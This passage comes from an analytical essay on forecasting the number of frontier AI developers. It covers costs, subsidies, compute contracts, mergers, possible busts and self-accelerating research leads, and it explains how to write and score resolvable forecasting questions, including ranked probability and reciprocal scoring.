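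- Following is cheap. DeepSeek reported training V3 for just over $5 million, while GPT-4 cost over $100 million and was a worse model. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, they argue, railways wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly either.
- Capability rises slowly with compute, so a developer can get close to the best model for a fraction of the cost.
- Fixed costs are small compared with demand. A $1 billion training run plus $5 billion of serving costs can bring in over $10 billion.
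- User data matters less now that developers improve models by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a large customer base doesn't automatically produce a better model.

Goldstein and Salib's comparison of costs with demand understates F, because final training runs are only a small part of what developers spend on research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue that year. They acknowledge that frontier developers lose money but attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. In Sutton's theory, developers have to make that investment to stay competitive.

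The evidence on fast followers is stronger, but Goldstein and Salib describe followers that arrive about six months later, too late to count as frontier developers under a three-month margin. Their argument can therefore be right about competition in the whole market even if only two developers remain at the frontier.

Cheap followers may even reduce the number of frontier developers, because they take customers who don't need the best model. If followers captured half of a $200 billion market, frontier developers would be left with $100 billion. With F at $12 billion, the number of frontier developers that could survive would fall from four to two, though the total number of developers could rise.

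Customers who switch easily let a newcomer win business quickly, but they also make price wars more likely. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports discounts of up to 75% and interprets price cutting as a bet that the survivors will eventually be able to charge monopoly prices. It also claims that AI companies lose money on virtually all their users. Anthropic's later accounts contradict this, at least when only the cost of serving users is counted.

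### Parents and states that pay for losses

In the entry model, a developer leaves when customers don't cover its costs. Google DeepMind and Meta don't have to, because their parent companies can pay. If a parent contributes B each year, its developer stays as long as

S × s² + B ≥ F

The developer with a 10% share and a $10 billion annual loss can therefore stay indefinitely if its parent is willing to cover the loss. Google's parent had more than $400 billion of revenue in 2025. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, by the AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies' wealth lets them absorb losses until they come out ahead.

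The parent company may also benefit in ways that don't show up as model revenue. Second Thoughts reports that Meta's AI work has apparently paid for itself through better advertising, although its general-purpose models have disappointed. A government can support a developer for strategic reasons, or lower the developer's costs by subsidising chips. Korinek and Vipra put China's latest state chip fund at $47.5 billion.

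For such developers, a forecaster should estimate how long the parent or state will keep paying, which depends more on its profits and priorities than on the developer's results. A developer with enough money to stay in the market can still fall behind the frontier, so the number of survivors is only an upper limit on the number of frontier developers.

### Compute commitments

A developer that has already promised to pay for compute can't save the money by leaving. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). The largest firm obligations account for almost exactly that share:

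| Partner | Firm obligation, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 |
| Amazon | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 |
| Total | 413.7 |

Other published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments reach $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that these totals combine obligations that have different terms, that they include spending that may never happen, and that Anthropic redacted the overall figure from its public filing. A forecaster estimating the risk of failure should count only what Anthropic must pay in any case.

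Spending commitments make developers less likely to exit at first, but they make exits more abrupt when they happen. Suppose a developer has $30 billion of annual revenue, $40 billion of committed compute costs and $10 billion of other costs. It loses $20 billion a year if it stays and $40 billion if it closes, because it still owes the compute costs, so it will stay as long as it can borrow. When it can no longer borrow, it has to sell itself or go bankrupt.

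Long contracts also affect other developers. If the leaders have reserved most of the chips due in the next few years, a newcomer with enough money may still be unable to get them. Anthropic told investors that the availability of compute would be the main limit on future demand for advanced AI.

### Renting chips to a rival

A developer that owns chips can also rent them out. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. To justify keeping the chips for itself, SpaceXAI would have to earn more than that from running its own models on them, and its total revenue had been below $1 billion a year. The deal then grew. Reuters put its maximum value at $84.5 billion in September, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives up to $120.5 billion, based on the public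 filing a month later.

Such a rental can increase concentration without anyone leaving the market. If about 280,000 H100e had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the HHI for the five largest compute users would have risen from 2,219 to about 2,350. The rent can also pay for SpaceXAI's next models. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August and, according to Epoch AI, plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e. So the arrangement doesn't show that SpaceXAI has given up competing, though it does mean selling compute can be more profitable for it.

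### Mergers

A merger between developers with percentage shares x and y raises the HHI by 2xy. If Google had bought Anthropic at the end of 2025, the HHI for compute would have risen by about 1,000 points, to 3,220. If Amazon had bought Anthropic instead, neither the HHI nor the number of frontier developers would have changed, because Amazon isn't one of the five developers, although it already supplies Anthropic with chips and sells its models.

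Some deals remove a developer without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra describe similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.ai. A forecaster who counts only completed acquisitions would miss all three.

A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of Anthropic's votes, which IBTimes UK notes could let the founders block a takeover. But a company in financial trouble may agree to a sale. *Of Miracles and Moats*, published in an investor's newsletter called Not Boring, describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's growth and its compute commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

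### A financial bust

In the Brookings Institution article *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The scale of spending makes the comparison with railways reasonable. According to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railways between 1870 and 1890. The railway boom brought financial panics and trusts, which were alliances of businesses that could charge monopoly prices.

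A bust could hit several developers at once because they share investors and suppliers. Sharma (2026) points out in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon, which is also its supplier, would report a loss on that stake just as Anthropic needed help.

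A bust matters for the forecast because it could make several developers leave at once. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If the exits are independent, the chance that at least three leave is 0.9%. Now suppose most of that risk comes from a bust, which has a 15% chance of occurring that year and would give each developer a 50% chance of leaving. If the risk is 3% in years without a bust, each developer's overall chance of leaving is still about 10%, but the chance that at least three leave rises to 7.5%.

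Some smaller developers might survive a bust, because unwanted chips would become cheaper, lowering F for anyone who still had money. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that research on open-weight models could survive a bust and support later innovation, but warns that infrastructure owners are better placed to keep the benefits than in past booms.

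### Automated research and the leader's lead

A developer with the best AI could use it to speed up its research, build still better AI and leave its rivals further behind. In Sutton's terms, this would increase what a newcomer could gain by outspending everyone, and so raise the lower bound on concentration. Vipra and Korinek expected that even gradual self-improvement would give lasting advantages only to incumbents that invested still more. The argument depends on several premises, and a lead might not grow if any of them is false.

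AI has to speed up research as a whole. Second Thoughts dates the start of this speedup to 2026. METR found that Anthropic's development doubled in speed in a year, which is consistent with that date, although more staff and compute also contributed.

The leader's researchers also need better AI than their rivals can get. Using a model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives them a head start that ends once rivals can buy the model. The leader could withhold its best model for longer, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for its compute.

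Faster work then has to produce faster progress, but experiments need chips, and a thousand AI researchers with no spare chips would mostly wait. This constrains a leader less if it puts most of its compute into research and internal use, as Anthropic does, although even Anthropic says it is short of chips.

The leader has to keep the resulting advances to itself for long enough to matter. Developers have become more secretive. In 2023, for example, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design, citing competition and safety. Yet open-weight models still trail the leading models by only about four months on public tests. Goldstein and Salib expect competitors to keep catching up quickly indefinitely, but their evidence comes from the period before AI did much research.

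Finally, the advantage has to grow faster than followers erode it. Let g be the extra progress the leader makes each month, as a fraction of its lead, and d the fraction of the lead that followers close each month by copying. Other things being equal,

lead next month = lead this month × (1 + g − d)

A three-month lead grows to 5.4 months in a year if g is 10% and d is 5%, and shrinks to 1.1 months if g is 2% and d is 10%. METR's finding gives a rough upper estimate of g, but nobody has a good estimate of d. If better AI caused the whole doubling in Anthropic's speed, AI that is three months more advanced makes research about 19% faster (2^(3/12) = 1.19). The leader would then gain 0.19 months on a three-month lead every month, so g would be about 6%. Since staff and compute explain part of the doubling, g is probably lower.

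Recent history is some evidence against a runaway lead so far. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic was clearly ahead in coding agents, the most useful AI tools for research, in late 2025 and early 2026, but OpenAI had largely caught up by the spring. Second Thoughts also notes that both companies were pulling away from the rest before AI could have sped up their research much, because early success attracts money, customers and staff. A growing gap between these two and everyone else would not by itself show that automated research caused it.

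A forecaster can treat a runaway lead as a separate state, as with an unreleased model that is far ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong research AI and kept pace with each other, the number of frontier developers would probably settle at two. It would fall to one only if either company pulled away from the other.

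## Writing questions that can be settled, and scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast on "Will frontier AI be concentrated in 2028?", because two people could agree on every fact about 2028 and still answer differently. A usable question needs a resolution rule that gives the same answer no matter who applies it.

### From a vague question to a precise one

1. Choose what to count. The number of developers matters most for regulation, so the question becomes "How many developers will be at the frontier in 2028?"
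2. Set the margin. Three months is about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the recent pace. A margin in points is easy to apply, but Epoch AI could stretch the scale, so the rule has to allow for that.
3. Decide when two companies are one developer. Google's stake in Anthropic shouldn't merge them, but a takeover should. Majority ownership is a workable dividing line.
4. Decide which models are eligible. Leaving out restricted models would miss some of the strongest, so any announced model with a public score should qualify. The rule also has to cover versions that use extra computation. In March 2026, including them changed the three-month count from three to one.
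5. Fix the date, and allow time for late scores. Ninety days would have been enough for five of the six publication delays in the earlier table, but not for o3's 117 days.
6. Name the source and the edition. State of AI would accept first place on any "major, widely followed" leaderboard as evidence of a Chinese lead, which leaves people to argue about which leaderboards qualify. Even the ECI gives a count of three or one for May 2026, depending on the edition.
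7. Say what happens if the source stops.

Existing questions provide for a replacement source in different ways. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* relies on Chatbot Arena and stays open if the site is temporarily down. If the site closes for good, the market will use "another resolution source", so traders can't know in advance which source that will be. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts about AI, has a better solution. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* quotes FRI's rule, which names one study "or a similar study selected by an FRI-appointed expert panel", so forecasters at least know who will choose the replacement.

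The finished question could read:

> How many developers will be at the AI frontier on 31 December 2028? A developer counts if its best eligible model scores no more than 3.5 points below the highest score of any eligible model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer is an organisation that pretrained the model itself. Organisations with the same majority owner on 31 December 2028 count as one. Minority stakes and cloud contracts make no difference. A model is eligible if its developer announced or released it by 31 December 2028 and Epoch AI's public table has a score for it on 31 March 2029. Restricted models and versions that use extra computation are eligible. The answer depends on the central scores in the table at noon UTC on 31 March 2029. Later revisions don't change it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are no longer 20 points apart, the margin is 17.5% of the distance between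 them. If Epoch AI hasn't updated the table since 30 September 2028, three judges, named before forecasting opens, will choose another public index and a margin worth three months of recent progress. If no two of them agree by 30 June 2029, the platform will cancel the question.

A rule like this is worth testing on past data before anyone forecasts. It gives two developers on the scores for 2 August 2026 but four with a margin of 7 points, so a platform should ask both versions of the question.

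### Questions that people have already asked

Few public forecasting questions are about how many developers lead. The closest is *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, by dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), on the forecasting site Metaculus. In November 2025, 67 forecasters expected six labs. A second Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), shows a range of 4.6 to 8.1 around that estimate.

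These questions appear to define a frontier lab by training compute rather than test results. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of the Metaculus question, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as the frontier labs in April 2023. It includes Meta, Amazon, Yandex and Hugging Face among the labs that would join them with about ten times as much training compute. None of these potential additions was within six months of the frontier on the ECI in August 2026, but Moonshot and Alibaba, which the question doesn't mention, both were. The forecast of six therefore isn't comparable with a count of two based on capability.

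Two related questions have been settled, both as yes. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) had a community forecast of 85% and was settled in September 2023. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) had a community forecast of 83% and was settled in May 2024. However, a three-month margin on the ECI would have excluded every Chinese developer at the time.

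Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks about developers that reach the lead within two years of being founded. Its 24 forecasters gave a 49% chance to zero or one, 36% to two or three, and 15% to four or more. The question doesn't cover labs that lose the lead, so the number of leaders could fall even if several newcomers joined them. It also puts zero and one in the same category, although one successful newcomer matters when there are only two or three leaders.

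Questions about the capability gap tend to compare countries or ranks. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks about the American lead on several benchmarks at the start of 2027 and had 11 forecasters. That lead could be a year even if five American developers were equally capable. Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February* shows a market on Chatbot Arena rankings that resolved to Google in 2026. A month later, four companies were within 25 Elo points of one another, so the third-ranked company may have been almost tied for first.

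Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* comes closer to a count. In May 2026 its prices were 77% for Google, 41% for OpenAI, 21% for xAI, and between 7% and 15% for eleven other companies. Anthropic wasn't among the 14. The prices add up to an expected 2.5 of these companies reaching first place, but 1.1 of that comes from the eleven others, which were little traded. Alibaba's price was 9% although nobody had traded it. The market also counts any company that leads at some point in the period, rather than the companies close to the lead on one date.

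Questions about how developers divide compute are even rarer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about whether anyone will pass 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and the answer won't show each developer's share of compute. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys cover related subjects. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes forecasts of technology companies' valuations and hiring, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of METR's time horizon. Neither announcement lists the number of developers at the frontier as a topic.

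### Asking about both the proxy and the target

A question about a proxy is easier to settle but can miss what people want to know. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that a crash by the end of 2026 would mean at least two of three things:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's is below $400 million;
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

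They acknowledge that the criteria are imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since earned far more than those amounts in both years, so a crash can no longer change the bet's outcome. Remmelt would lose even if AI share prices fell by 80% in December 2026.

The finished question about developers has the same weakness, because it can't count models without a public score. One solution is to ask for two forecasts, one of the public count and one of the real count given each possible public count. The chance of the target is then

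P(target) = sum over all proxy results x of P(x) × P(target given x)

In this invented example, the target is that at most two developers are at the frontier when unreleased models are included:

| Public count | Chance of this count | Chance of the target, given this count | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 85% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 13.5% |
| 4 or more | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

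When the public count is published, the platform can score the second column. If the count is three, the forecast for the target falls from 60% to 45%. The platform can't score the third column without new evidence about hidden models, but asking for it shows why forecasters disagree. Two forecasters who both say 60% may have very different views of public tests and of unreleased models.

Conditional forecasts work badly when a condition is very unlikely. In Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters expected artificial general intelligence in May 2030 if three frontier labs made a joint commitment and in April 2028 if they didn't. Late in 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave the commitment a 0.5% chance, so they had little reason to work hard on the forecast that depended on it. The labs made no such commitment, and Metaculus cancelled that forecast.

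The difference between two conditional forecasts can reflect the circumstances that lead to a policy as well as the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so forecasters may expect more deaths with a mandate even if they believe masks save lives. Similarly, regulators are more likely to break up AI companies if the market is very concentrated. The table above avoids this problem because it uses the public count only as evidence about the real one.

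### Scoring a forecast of a count

If the answer is three, a forecaster who expected four was closer than one who expected five. The ranked probability score takes this into account by comparing cumulative chances:

score = sum over k of (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Fₖ is the forecast chance that the count is k or fewer, and Oₖ is 1 if the actual count is k or fewer and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For the earlier distribution with independent errors, the calculation is:

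| k | Chance of exactly k | Fₖ | Squared error if the answer is 3 | Squared error if the answer is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.694 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.961 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Score | | | 0.14 | 0.73 |

A forecaster who was certain of three would score 0 if right, 1 if off by one and 2 if off by two. (Some people divide the total by the number of categories minus one, so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same version.)

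On average, forecasters get the best score by reporting what they believe. If the distribution in the table is right, an honest forecaster can expect a score of 0.42, while one who claims to be certain of three can expect 0.56. But a prize for first place changes the incentive. If everyone else reports the honest distribution, the forecaster who claims certainty has a 49% chance of winning outright. Good Judgment Open ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. This helps to separate skill from easy questions, but rewarding only the top few places would still encourage people to exaggerate their confidence.

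We also learn very little from one settled question about who forecasts better. The earlier two-state distribution, which allowed for an unreleased model far ahead of the rest, scores 0.22 if the answer is three and 0.64 if it is two. Even if that wider distribution is exactly right, its average score is only about 0.014 better than the narrower one's. Detecting that difference reliably would take well over 100 independent questions. A platform that asks for the count once a year would need more than a century, so it should also score forecasters on many related questions, such as each developer's lag.

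### When the answer comes late or never

If nobody outside the companies knows the answer to a question yet, a platform can wait to settle it until the information appears. Anthropic's 2025 compute spending, for example, appeared in its share-sale filing ten months after the year ended. Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training* settles on the first credible report of the compute used to train a certain model. If people disagree about the method, Epoch AI's is used, and if they disagree about what is credible, a one-week poll decides. Settling a question this way can take years. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025 and has until December 2030 to settle.

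Questions that wait for later evidence need a deadline, and the platform should cancel them if the deadline passes without any. If it settled them as "no" instead, forecasters would have to predict whether a developer will disclose its compute, not just how much it has. The questions that do settle will mostly concern listed companies and open-weight developers, so a forecaster's record on them may not carry over to more secretive developers.

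An expert panel can settle a question without waiting for publication, but it needs a precise task. The answer to Manifold's *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* depends on whether people commonly place xAI in the same tier as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The factors listed include funding, new models and media mentions, so two reasonable judges could disagree. The rule on takeovers is much clearer. xAI wouldn't count if an existing top lab absorbed it, but could still count if a company outside the top group bought it.

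People can also misread a panel's answer. FRI asked forecasters what percentage of its panel would choose each of several AI scenarios in 2030. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, points out that 30% of the votes isn't a 30% probability. A forecaster who expects 30% of panellists to choose a scenario would give the same answer whether they were 99% sure of that figure or only 51% sure.

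It would be better to ask the panel for a probability for each count and then average the forecaster's score over those probabilities. Suppose the panel is 70% sure of three developers and 30% sure of two. The forecast in the table would score 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.73, or about 0.31, and the best possible score would be 0.21. A panel of outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could do this without publishing any confidential results, but the developers could withdraw that access.

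### Rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues propose a method for questions that may never have an answer. They divide forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to look for the truth should do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without communicating.

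Forecasters could all get the full reward by agreeing on zero, or on the first number in a web search, instead of on the truth. Karger and colleagues show that such an agreement stops being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do careful work, and if careful work leads people to the same answer. Forecasters of AI compute have an obvious shortcut, because they all know where to find Epoch AI's median.

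In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. They were randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments), and a control group had no reward for accuracy.

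| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The figures are group medians on a standardised scale, and lower is better. For central forecasts, the two rewarded groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the control group. Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching outcomes.

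That second result seems more relevant to forecasting a count, because such a forecast is a whole distribution. But the measure adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, so it gives narrow ranges better scores even when the uncertainty is real. The reciprocal group's typical range was at least as wide on all ten questions, which could explain the difference. A larger limitation is that these were short-term questions with plenty of public data, unlike questions about unreleased models.

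In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. But their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

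This supports the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it doesn't penalize errors both teams share. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have lost money. Likewise, two teams that trust the same mistaken estimate of Google DeepMind's compute could agree perfectly and earn the full reward.

Private information is a related problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with a confidential model, because the few people who know about it can't tell their teammates and would score better by forecasting as if it didn't exist.

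Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present such methods as a supplement to scoring against real outcomes. A platform could combine the two by mixing questions that will settle with ones that may not, and using reciprocal scoring only for the latter. If both teams' forecasts were too low on most of the settled questions about lags, that would be a reason to raise their forecasts on the unsettled ones, even where the teams agreed.
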